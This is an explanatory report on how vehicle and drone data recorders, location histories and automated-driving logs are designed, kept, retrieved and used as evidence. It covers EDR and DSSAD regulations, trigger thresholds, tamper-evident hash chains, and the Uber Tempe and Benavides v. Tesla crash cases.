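A company that fails to comply risks permit restrictions or suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Position records are excellent evidence of whether it complied, because the DMV can check each car's track to the second against the times of the message and the instruction.

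### What a location history reveals

The same kind of track shows where a private owner sleeps, works and worships. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary had collected and sold precise locations and driving data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. The data included hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*. Consumer reporting agencies allegedly put this data into reports that insurers used to set prices and deny coverage. According to the FTC, drivers paid more for insurance because they had signed up for a connected-car service.

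The companies settled, and the FTC finalised its order in January 2026. The order bans them for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, they must also get express consent before collecting, using or sharing connected-vehicle data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. Owners can ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted and, where the car allows it, turn off precise location tracking.

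Volkswagen exposed location data by mistake rather than selling it. In 2024 its software subsidiary Cariad left a copy of a server's memory open to the internet, and the copy contained login credentials for the company's cloud storage. Flüpke and Kreil reported in *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress, that the storage held about 893 million positions from 807,357 electric cars, or roughly 1,100 per car, going back about two years. Separate files held more than 600,000 customer records with names and email addresses. They could work out from the positions who parked at an intelligence agency, when somebody visited a brothel and where parents took their children to school.

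Volkswagen said it had fixed the error and that no passwords or payment data were affected, according to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). This does not address the main concern, which is that the leak could reveal home addresses, and customers cannot change those as easily as passwords.

Storing less precise positions is one safeguard, and the exposure tested it by accident. The files gave coordinates to six decimal places for 468,721 cars and to one decimal place for the other 338,636. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so six decimal places locate a point to about 11 cm and one decimal place to about 11 km. The satellite receivers were not accurate to 11 cm, but an error of a few metres still identifies a driveway. The positions with one decimal place showed little more than the owner's town. Flüpke and Kreil list the failure to shorten the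 coordinates among Volkswagen's mistakes.

Limiting data to a stated purpose would have prevented more of the harm. Volkswagen said it used charging data to improve its batteries. Steevens points out in *Comment on the VW data breach* that this requires the state of charge and the distance driven, not the place and exact time of each charge. To help an owner find a parked car, the system could send the car's position once, on request, and then delete it. Short retention limits the damage when other protections fail. If Volkswagen had deleted positions after 30 days, the intruders would have found about one twenty-fourth as many positions, assuming the cars reported at a steady rate.

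Logged access means recording who looked up which vehicle, when and why. It deters employees from using the data to track a former partner, for example, provided that somebody reads the log. It also lets a company check, after a leak, whether anyone else accessed the data. Logging does not reduce the amount of data exposed, so it is a poor substitute for deletion.

Each of these protections can make an investigation harder. A position to the nearest 11 km is useless for reconstructing a crash, and a company that deletes everything after a day may destroy evidence before anyone asks for it. A sensible compromise is to keep precise positions in the vehicle, overwrite them quickly and save them only after a serious event. UN rules for crash recorders go further and exclude location altogether.

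Drone pilots have less protection because their signal is public by design. The session ID hides a pilot's identity from bystanders, but the same message gives them the pilot's location. Tyler Brennan, the owner of a drone-racing business, argued in court that Remote ID amounted to a warrantless search. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022, largely because drones fly in public view. The court reviewed the rule on its face rather than any particular use of it, and a government archive of every flight would raise a harder legal question.

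### What a trace leaves open

Suppose a surveying company's drone leaves its planned route, hovers over a private garden for 40 seconds and flies home. The householder complains, and the police have a complete Remote ID trace showing the drone's serial number, its position every second and where the controller was. They find the company's name in the registry.

The pilot may have been spying on the householder. The drone may have lost its radio link and hovered, as programmed, before returning automatically. It may have stopped to avoid a bird, or a colleague in the office may have changed the route. If someone was spoofing its satellite signal, it may never have been over the garden. Any of these could produce the same broadcast positions. The control station's location does not show who gave the order, because two people may have been standing there, or the drone may have been flying itself.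 To decide between these explanations, the police need information that a Remote ID message does not contain: the commands the drone received, the state of its radio link and what its sensors detected.

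## Choosing what to record, when and for how long

The surveying company's drone could have saved the data that the police lacked, but only if its designers had decided beforehand to store it. Carmakers face the same decision, which regulators have partly made for them. A car with an automated driving system (ADS) can have three separate records of one crash.

### Three records of one crash

The event data recorder (EDR) is usually in the airbag controller and records the crash itself. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the international rules for EDRs in cars and vans. Under the regulation, they are meant to help people investigate crashes and study how safety equipment such as airbags performed.

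The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automation was doing and the requests it issued to people. According to UNECE's *Review of the existing national / regional activities*, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose was to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated driving system was in control. Others may use the data to decide liability, but because that was not the main purpose, a court may find that the data lack something important.

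The maker's own logs are engineering data. They can include camera and laser data, the objects the software detected, the path it planned and the messages it exchanged with remote staff. They are usually the richest of the three records, and the maker largely decides what goes into them.

| | EDR | DSSAD | Maker's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigating crashes and checking restraints | Monitoring safety and showing when the ADS was in control | Finding faults and improving the software |
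| Trigger | Sudden change of speed, or an airbag or similar device firing | Set events such as activation; a collision for detailed data | Whatever the maker chooses |
| Contents | Speed, pedals, steering, belts, airbags | Time-stamped events; vehicle motion, sensor information and images around a triggering event | Potentially everything the sensors and software produce |
| Duration | Five seconds before the crash under UN rules, and up to about 0.3 seconds after it | A single entry per event; images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | From seconds to whole journeys |
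| Retention | Until a later event overwrites it, or permanently if locked | Until newer entries overwrite it, subject to national law | Maker's policy, subject to law |
| Who can read it | People with a suitable tool, subject to national law | People with a suitable tool, subject to national law; on/off data also appear on a display in the vehicle | The maker, and others if it agrees or the law compels it |

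Suppose a Level 3 car signals its driver to take over and hits a stationary lorry nine seconds later. The EDR would show that the driver braked half a second before impact, and the DSSAD would show when the car issued the takeover request. Probably only the maker's logs would show that the radar had detected the lorry and the software had misclassified it as an overhead sign and ignored it. An investigator with only the EDR data would see that the driver braked too late and might wrongly blame the driver, as in the cases Elish describes.

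### What the crash recorder holds

Under Regulation No. 160, the EDR stores speed, accelerator position, braking and steering twice a second for the five seconds before impact. It also stores whether systems such as automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control were active. After impact, it measures the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second and records when each airbag fired. The driver cannot switch the recorder off. UNECE does not require makers to add sensors to collect this data, but if a fitted sensor has failed, the recorder must store the fault.

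The regulation excludes the vehicle's identification number and location, information about the driver, the date and time, and audio and video. Anyone who obtains the data therefore learns how a car crashed but not whose car it was or where it had been. However, the data alone cannot prove which crash they came from, so investigators have to use indirect evidence, such as the ignition counter. If the recorder stored the crash at cycle 4,210 and somebody downloaded the data at cycle 4,212, the car had been switched on only about twice since. A download at cycle 4,600 would suggest an older crash.

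In the United States, carmakers can choose whether to fit a recorder, but any they fit must meet a separate regulation. The regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies. Its *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a final rule published that December, lengthens the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. An investigator would have about 200 readings of the car's speed instead of about ten. As published, the rule applies to most manufacturers from 1 September 2027, to small-volume manufacturers two years later, and to altered or multi-stage vehicles from September 2030.

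The change followed a study that Congress ordered in 2015. Researchers at Virginia Tech first looked at past crashes and found that five-second recordings often missed the start of the driver's attempt to avoid the crash. The start was missing in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. They then used recordings of ordinary driving to measure how long drivers' pre-crash actions last.

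| Type of crash | Half of cases fit within | 90% of cases fit within |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 s | 16.0 to 18.6 s |
| Leaving the road | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

Intersections account for most of the extra time, because a car can take 15 seconds to approach and cross a wide one. The study measured people driving, but 20 seconds also suits automated cars. If the driver of a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h ignores a takeover request, the car takes about 19 seconds to stop, so a five-second record would contain none of the driver's behaviour during the request.

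NHTSA proposed eight seconds of recording in 2004 but settled on five in 2006, partly because it feared that longer recording could overload the recorder's processor and lose all the data. In UN negotiations, governments and industry still disagreed in June 2026 about how often the UN recorder should take readings, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed new version of Regulation No. 160 would also change the conditions that trigger recording.

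### What the automated-driving recorder adds

The DSSAD provisions of UN Regulation No. 185, due to take effect in January 2027, are in Annex 8. The recorder group had moved most of them there from earlier guidance by January 2026, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for time-stamped entries for events such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the operational design domain (ODD) and starting a fallback response. It also calls for time-series data on the vehicle's motion and sensor information throughout a triggering event such as a collision.

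A taxi that drives into fog might make four entries:

- 08:14:02, ADS switched on
- 08:31:40, vehicle left its ODD
- 08:31:42, fallback began
- 08:31:55, vehicle stopped

These few bytes show that the car took about two seconds to respond to the fog and 13 more to stop. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, recommends separate entries for leaving the ODD and starting the fallback so that overseers can measure the response time. The entries do not show whether the taxi stopped on the shoulder or in a live lane. They also do not show whether the fog was already too thick at 08:25, because the car logs its exit from the ODD only when it detects it.

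Images can settle questions like these if the car records them at the right time. The draft regulation included images in the time-series data but left blank the field for whether they were mandatory. An April 2026 correction, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, filled in "Mandatory", with an interval from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. The working party adopted that change in May, a month before the World Forum adopted the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same correction for the parallel Global Technical Regulation.

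Seven seconds of recording before the crash in Tempe would have covered the period in which Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman. It would not cover a takeover request made ten seconds before a crash, though the request would have its own time-stamped entry. The recording could also stop too early. If a car stopped on top of a pedestrian, stayed there for eight seconds and then pulled away, the images would end with the car standing still, unless the movement triggered a second recording.

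An investigator needs both images of what was in front of the car and object data showing what the software took it to be, to tell whether the camera's view was blocked or the software misread the scene. In end-to-end systems, where one network turns camera images into steering and braking, the software may never produce a list of objects for the recorder to copy. Without object data, investigators could see that a pedestrian was there and that the car did not brake, but they would have to rerun the network to find out why. The European Commission submitted a proposal on recording for end-to-end systems in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*.

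Older cars will keep simpler recorders. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires time-stamped entries for events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, but does not require images. Sweden's representative asked in January 2026 whether the two sets of rules would be aligned.

Standards bodies have also written specifications for these recorders. SAE J3197, first published in 2020, defines a minimum set of data elements, triggers and a common format for an ADS data logger. IEEE 1616.1, from 2023, covers data storage systems for automated driving. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, so they help mainly by making different makers' records comparable. China's GB 44497, published in 2024, is mandatory and took effect in January 2026. A maker selling the same car in China, Europe and the United States may therefore have to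 fit different recorders or build one that meets the strictest version of each requirement.

### What a deceleration trigger misses

Regulation No. 160 requires the EDR to save an event when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, lengthwise or sideways. The EDR must also save an event when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, or when the car activates a device that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up to cushion the head. The regulation does not require a car to have such a bonnet.

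The EDR's threshold, a change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds, is an average deceleration of 14.8 m/s². A car braking at its hardest on a dry road manages about 8 to 10 m/s². Braking alone therefore cannot reach the threshold, and the EDR saves no data if the car stops half a metre short of a child.

It may save nothing if the car hits the child, either. If a pedestrian of mass m ends up moving with a car of mass M that was travelling at speed v, the impact slows the car by

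Δv = v × m / (M + m)

A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg adult at 40 km/h loses 40 × 75 / 2,075, or about 1.4 km/h. If the driver is also braking at 8 m/s², the car loses another 4.3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total of 5.8 km/h is still below the threshold. Without braking, the car would have to hit the pedestrian at more than 220 km/h to reach it. The EDR of a car without a pop-up bonnet could therefore have no record of a crash that killed a pedestrian.

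Chapman calls triggers of this kind lagging measures. They rarely save an event that wasn't dangerous, but they miss many minor events. Severe crashes are also too rare to be used to estimate a fleet's risk. Leading measures detect situations that could have ended in a crash, such as sudden swerves, broken traffic rules and uncertainty about what an object is. The best-known leading measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 12 m from a cyclist and closing at 8 m/s, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

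### The dispute over time to collision

Britain's delegation circulated a paper on near misses to the UN recorder group in January 2025, and the European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger for the DSSAD that November. Two trade associations, OICA for vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA for European suppliers, had already submitted a position paper on the idea, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SAE sent suggestions on thresholds later in November. In December the Commission submitted a proposal covering "Euclidean" and "predicted" versions.

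A Euclidean measure of time to collision uses the straight-line distance between two objects. If two cars approach each other in neighbouring lanes at 15 m/s each, the distance between them shrinks by about 30 m/s when they are 45 m apart. This gives a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, although the cars will pass safely. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, nearly every oncoming car on a two-lane road would trigger a recording.

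A predicted measure would compare the paths the two cars are expected to take and ignore most of these encounters. But if the system under investigation makes the prediction, its errors will also affect what is recorded. If a car wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, and she steps out but gets clear just in time, the trigger may never fire and the near miss will not be recorded. A separate, simpler calculation would be less vulnerable to such errors, though it would still depend on the car having detected the pedestrian.

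The table compares the EDR's trigger with a time-to-collision trigger that uses predicted paths.

| Event | EDR trigger | Time-to-collision trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits a wall and an airbag opens | Saved | Saved if the car detected the wall |
| Car hits a pedestrian at 40 km/h | Usually lost without a pop-up bonnet | Saved if the car detected the pedestrian |
| Car brakes hard and stops half a metre short | Lost | Saved |
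| Pedestrian clears the car's path half a second before it arrives | Lost | Often lost, because the predicted paths never meet |
| Taxi passes a school bus that is letting children off | Lost | Lost unless a child is in its path |

Chapman lists a different measure, post-encroachment time, for the pedestrian who barely gets out of the way. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. No single measure covers every near miss, and Chapman notes that suitable thresholds vary with the vehicle, the country and the type of road. He also warns that cameras detect objects less reliably within about 2 m, where many low-speed conflicts end.

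He recommends using lagging and leading measures together. That seems right, provided that the recorder stores less data for a near miss than for a crash, and for less time. After a collision, it should save images and keep them, while after a near miss it could save the positions and speeds of nearby objects and delete them after a month or so. The UN guidance gives collisions as its example of a triggering event, so records of most near misses will probably stay in the makers' own logs, and a regulator will see them only if the maker reports them or has to hand them over.

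### Triggers for lorries and buses

The deceleration problem is worse for heavier vehicles. If a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 50 km/h runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car, the lorry slows by only 1.8 km/h. UN Regulation No. 169, which covers recorders in heavy vehicles, therefore uses other triggers, including the vehicle's last stop, the action of safety systems, and sudden deceleration.

The industry thinks all three triggers are unreliable signs of a crash. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) points out that the saved data may not come from just before, during or just after a crash. The associations consider the sudden-deceleration trigger too sensitive for a recorder that must keep time-series data for several months. A city bus that brakes sharply twice a day produces about 360 recordings in six months, and hardly any of them will involve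 a collision.

OICA and CLEPA would trigger recording using a detected collision, together with either an optional trigger from the airbag system or a new independent one. This would save a lot of memory. But an airbag is unlikely to open when a lorry turns across a cyclist, so unless the new trigger can sense such an impact, the recording would depend on the lorry detecting the collision. Lorry drivers are most likely to overlook these crashes, which are also the ones where a recording would be most useful.

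### How much space the images take

A recorder can be more generous with its triggers if each recording is small. Suppose a car has six cameras and compresses each video stream to 8 megabits per second. Fourteen seconds of images take up

6 × 8 Mbit/s × 14 s = 672 Mbit = 84 MB

Uncompressed video at 1080p has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per frame, three bytes per pixel and, here, 30 frames per second:

6 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 14 ≈ 15.7 billion bytes, or 15.7 GB

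The uncompressed recording is about 187 times larger than the compressed one, so a cheap memory card could hold hundreds of compressed events but only a few uncompressed ones. A near-miss trigger that fired ten times a day would produce 840 MB of compressed video per car per day, or about 300 GB a year. Saving the positions of 50 objects ten times a second, at 20 bytes each, would take only 140 kB per event.

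Video compression discards fine detail, particularly in dark areas, so it may remove most traces of a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. The driving software usually works from the images before compression. If an engineer later runs the compressed video through the same network, it may detect a pedestrian it missed at the time of the crash, or miss one it detected. Object data saved at the time of the crash therefore give investigators better evidence of what the software detected.

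Saving all the data is practical only for a fleet that can unload it. At the compressed rate, six cameras produce 21.6 GB an hour. A taxi working ten hours a day would produce 216 GB, and 3,000 such taxis would produce about 650 TB a day. Makers therefore choose which parts to keep based on their engineering needs, which may differ from an investigator's.

### Putting the records on one timeline

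The EDR counts from "time zero", roughly the start of the impact, and records no date or clock time. The DSSAD uses clock time, and each camera may have its own clock. A cheap quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day unless something corrects it, such as a satellite signal. Investigators align the records by finding an event that appears in several of them, usually the impact.

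If a DSSAD stores timestamps in whole seconds and drops the fractions, the time between two events is uncertain by almost two seconds. Suppose it records a takeover request at 14:03:07 and a collision at 14:03:16. The driver had between eight and ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 72 m in two seconds.

The timing of crash recorder data is less precise than the labels suggest. Under Regulation No. 160, a reading labelled one second before impact may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself. If that reading shows the brake "on", the driver may have braked a second before the crash or only as it happened. With readings every half second, an investigator may also be unable to tell whether the driver braked and switched off the automation, or the automation switched itself off and the driver braked in response. A court could reach opposite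 conclusions depending on which happened. NHTSA expects ten readings a second to reduce this uncertainty, but says that true synchronisation may not be possible for data that travel over the vehicle's network.

Makers can avoid much of the problem by using one clock for every recorder and giving each entry a serial number. Regulation No. 157 already requires entries with the same timestamp to show the order in which they occurred.

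### Losing power and running out of space

Until something triggers it, a recorder keeps only recent data in temporary memory, continually overwriting the oldest. Once triggered, the recorder copies this data to permanent memory. Temporary memory loses its contents when the power fails, so data can be lost if a serious crash cuts the battery cable before the copy is complete.

An EDR can handle this because its record is small. Even under the new American rule, seven measurements taken 200 times each come to about 3 kB, at two bytes per value. A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, keeps the recorder running long enough to save the record.

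Images are much harder to protect. To record seven seconds after a crash, the car has to keep its cameras and computer running even though the battery may have failed. If they draw 200 watts, they need 1,400 joules, while the capacitors in an airbag controller typically hold only a few. The car therefore needs a backup battery where the crash is unlikely to damage it. It could also send the data elsewhere, since draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows DSSAD data to be stored on or off the vehicle. But 84 MB takes over a minute to send at 10 megabits per second, so the car would have to send a few important entries first.

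Permanent memory also fills up eventually. Regulation No. 160 requires room for at least three events and normally lets new ones replace the oldest. If an airbag or pedestrian-protection device fires, the recorder must lock the event so that later ones cannot overwrite it. In a car without a single-use restraint for frontal crashes, it also locks frontal impacts that change the speed by more than 25 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A low-speed side impact that opens no airbag stays unlocked, and three later events could erase it. The owner therefore has good reason to have the data copied before driving the car again.

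A note in Regulation No. 157 equates 2,500 time-stamped DSSAD entries with about six months of use, or 14 a day. A commuter who switches the system on and off in stop-and-go traffic might produce 40 a day and fill the same space in two months. That could be too short if the driver receives a speeding notice in the third month and says the car was driving itself. The entries are small, and storing ten times as many would cost almost nothing, so the main argument for a short period is privacy.

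### Showing that nobody changed the record

People with access to a recorder may have reasons to alter it. A driver could want an entry showing that the automation was on, and a maker could want an earlier takeover request. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different string. The recorder calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

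hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes the time of the takeover request in entry 500 from 14:03:07 to 14:03:01, hash 500 and every hash after it will no longer match. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of the last hash can recalculate the chain and find that somebody changed the record.

A copy of the latest hash has to be kept out of reach of whoever might alter the data. Someone who controls the whole recorder could edit entry 500 and recalculate every later hash, leaving a chain that looks intact. A secure chip can prevent this by signing the hashes with a key that nobody can extract, or the car can send its latest hash to an independent body every few minutes. If the car last did so at 14:00 and crashed at 14:03, the outside copy does not protect the entries in between, and anyone able to delete the end of the chain could remove them without breaking the earlier part. Regular entries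 that show only that the recorder is working would at least make such a gap visible.

A valid chain shows that the stored entries have not changed since the recorder hashed them, but not that they were accurate. If a faulty sensor reports 40 km/h when the car is doing 60, the chain will still be valid with the wrong speed in it. It also cannot reveal events that never reached the recorder, such as a taxi's illegal pass of a school bus that its software did not recognise.

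## Retrieving the record and deciding who is responsible

After a serious crash, investigators have to retrieve the records from the car and the manufacturer's servers without altering them. They then check the records against evidence the car did not produce, such as street camera footage, which can expose a faulty speed sensor where a hash chain cannot. Prosecutors, insurers and courts use the results to decide who is responsible, under rules that differ considerably between countries.

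### From the wreck to the report

The evidence can change before anyone looks at it. If a damaged car still has power, its computers may start up, connect to the phone network, install an update and overwrite old data. An investigator should cut the car off from the network, have it towed to locked storage and leave its computers off until there is a plan for copying their data.

Evidence outside the car is often more urgent to secure. A shop camera may overwrite its footage within a week or two, and the maker may delete logs on a schedule, so the investigator writes to everyone who might hold data and lists what they must keep. For an automated car, the list should include uploaded sensor clips, messages to and from remote staff, and the exact software version running at the time, including its trained weights.

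The investigator then copies the memory bit by bit, using equipment that cannot write to the original, and calculates a hash of the original and of the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is exact, and experts for each side can work on duplicates while the original stays sealed. A log of everyone who handled the parts helps a court rule out that any were swapped.

Sometimes the recorder is too badly damaged to read in the normal way. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, describe recovering data from a Mercedes van's airbag controller after the connections on its memory chip had burnt. They practised on blank chips, then removed the silicon from the back of the real one and used an electron microscope to image the electrical charge in its memory cells. The chip stores six check bits for every 32 bits of data, and all the check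 bits matched the recovered data, which is strong evidence that the copy had no errors. They copied the data into a matching donor module, and a standard tool could then read the crash record.

The recovered data also matched a direct reading of the raw memory, but that reading used a secret method, so an opposing expert could not repeat it. A defence lawyer might also question the ignition counter, which read 26,577 in the crash record and 50,449 at the download, as if someone had started the van almost 24,000 times after the crash. The later number may have come from the donor module, but an investigator should establish that before using the counter to date the crash. The laboratory equipment costs several hundred thousand euros, so few cases will justify recovering data this way.

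Investigators also have to align outside recordings with the car's timeline. If a shop camera's clock is 94 seconds fast, they subtract 94 seconds from its times, then check the corrected times against the time of the impact.

The camera can also provide an independent estimate of speed. Suppose it records 25 frames a second, and a van takes 21 frames, or 0.84 seconds, to pass two lamp posts 12 m apart. Its speed is then about 51 km/h. The van could have passed each post between frames, so the true time is between 20 and 22 frames and the speed between 49 and 54 km/h. A recorder reading of 53 km/h is consistent with that range, while a reading of 40 km/h would suggest a faulty sensor or badly aligned clocks.

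The report should give such ranges instead of single figures and list any explanations the evidence has not ruled out. It should also include the data and method so that the other side can repeat the work.

### Reading a real crash record

The van's recorder stored its speed every half second. These are the first four readings.

| Time before impact | Speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 54 km/h | Off |
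| 4.5 s | 53 km/h | On |
| 4.0 s | 48 km/h | On |
| 3.5 s | 43 km/h | On |

To estimate how far the van travelled, an investigator takes the average speed in each half-second interval, multiplies by the time and divides by 3.6 to convert to metres:

0.5 × (53.5 + 50.5 + 45.5) / 3.6 ≈ 20.8 m

Over the last second of this period, the speed fell from 53 to 43 km/h, an average deceleration of

(53 − 43) / 3.6 ≈ 2.8 m/s²

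If the recorder rounded each speed to the nearest whole number, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.1 m/s².

The brake was off 5.0 seconds before impact and on at 4.5 seconds, so the driver started braking between those two readings. The van covered about 7.4 m in that half second. An expert who told a court that braking began exactly 4.5 seconds before impact would be claiming more than the record supports. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react to the danger, they noticed it more than a second before the recording began.

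Skorobogatov and Vertal describe the braking as intensive, but the van slowed only from 33 to 19 km/h in the last 2.5 seconds. That is about 1.6 m/s², while hard braking on a dry road can reach 8. The recorder also shows that the anti-lock brakes were working throughout those 2.5 seconds, so the tyres had reached the limit of their grip. A very slippery road could explain this, and a weather report or photographs of the scene could confirm it. Someone who saw only the speeds might conclude that the driver had barely tried to stop.

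One entry showed that the airbag warning light was already on before the crash, which drew attention to people who were not there. Investigators found that nobody had replaced the seat-belt tensioners after an earlier collision, and concluded that the resulting fault had kept the driver's airbag from opening.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

This van had an ordinary human driver. The self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 stored much more data than the van did, including how its software classified her. A camera inside also filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB published the recorded sequence in November 2019.

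| Time before impact | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The label changes to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | The label is "unknown"; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The label is "bicycle" again; the software recognises the danger and starts a one-second delay |
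| 0.2 s | The delay ends; the car sounds an alarm and begins to slow |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along a lane.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the system gave false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. When the delay began, the car was about 23 m from Herzberg and travelling at about 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 15 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Uber had also programmed the car to brake hard after the delay only if that would prevent the collision entirely.

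The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It added that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation works well. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

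An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in March 2019. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This looks like Elish's moral crumple zone, though the prosecution was not necessarily wrong. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the evidence that she was looking down is strong. But the delay made her the only protection against a sudden emergency, and the people who chose it faced no charges. The logs recorded in detail what she did in the last seconds before the crash, but not who at Uber approved the delay or whether anyone objected. Prosecutors would have needed emails, meeting notes and testimony to find that out.

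Even the evidence about Vasquez was incomplete. The camera showed where she was looking, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Neither record alone could establish whether she was watching the programme or, as her lawyers said, only listening to it and checking work messages on another phone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Uber's logs were available to investigators from the start, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* spent years trying to get the equivalent data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon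 Angulo.

Moments later the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of its camera and sensor data to Tesla. The server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes what happened next.

About two months after the crash, a Florida police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a memory stick and said the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching on the computer was risky because it could start an update that overwrote the snapshot.

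Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), the company said it had searched its servers for the car's identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms that let him access the data himself. Working from a forensic copy, he took only minutes to find key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. He did not testify at the trial.

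It remains unclear what happened to Tesla's own copy of the data. One of its engineers testified that somebody had probably deleted it deliberately, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it.

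Both sides then relied on the snapshot. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 m) away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 m). Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs said it showed that the car had planned a path straight through the SUV and never warned him that the road was ending.

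The car was 170 feet from the SUV and travelling at 62 mph, which left 1.9 seconds before impact. It needed about 157 feet to stop at 8 m/s², so it could have stopped only if it had braked almost at once. A warning at that point would have come too late for a man looking for his phone. If the car had not detected the SUV earlier, the snapshot does little to show that an alarm would have saved anyone. It also doesn't prove Tesla's point, which depends on how soon an attentive person would have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road. Establishing that requires testing visibility at the scene at night.

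The plaintiffs' case depended on more than those last two seconds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three design defects the plaintiffs alleged: Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, the car had no camera to check the driver's attention, and it did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

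Tesla (2025) replied in a court filing that no car sold in 2019 had all those features and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. It counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. Warnings do not excuse a design that leaves people inattentive, but McGee's use of the accelerator is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a car that brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator creates other dangers.

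In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had been more successful at blaming the driver in an earlier Autopilot trial, where the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the victims in *Benavides* were outside the car.

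Tesla argues that the dispute over the missing data inflamed the jury. The judge had ruled that the dispute could not support punitive damages but let the plaintiffs mention it in closing as a sign that Tesla knew of the defects. The dispute may well have affected the verdict, but nobody can tell how much.

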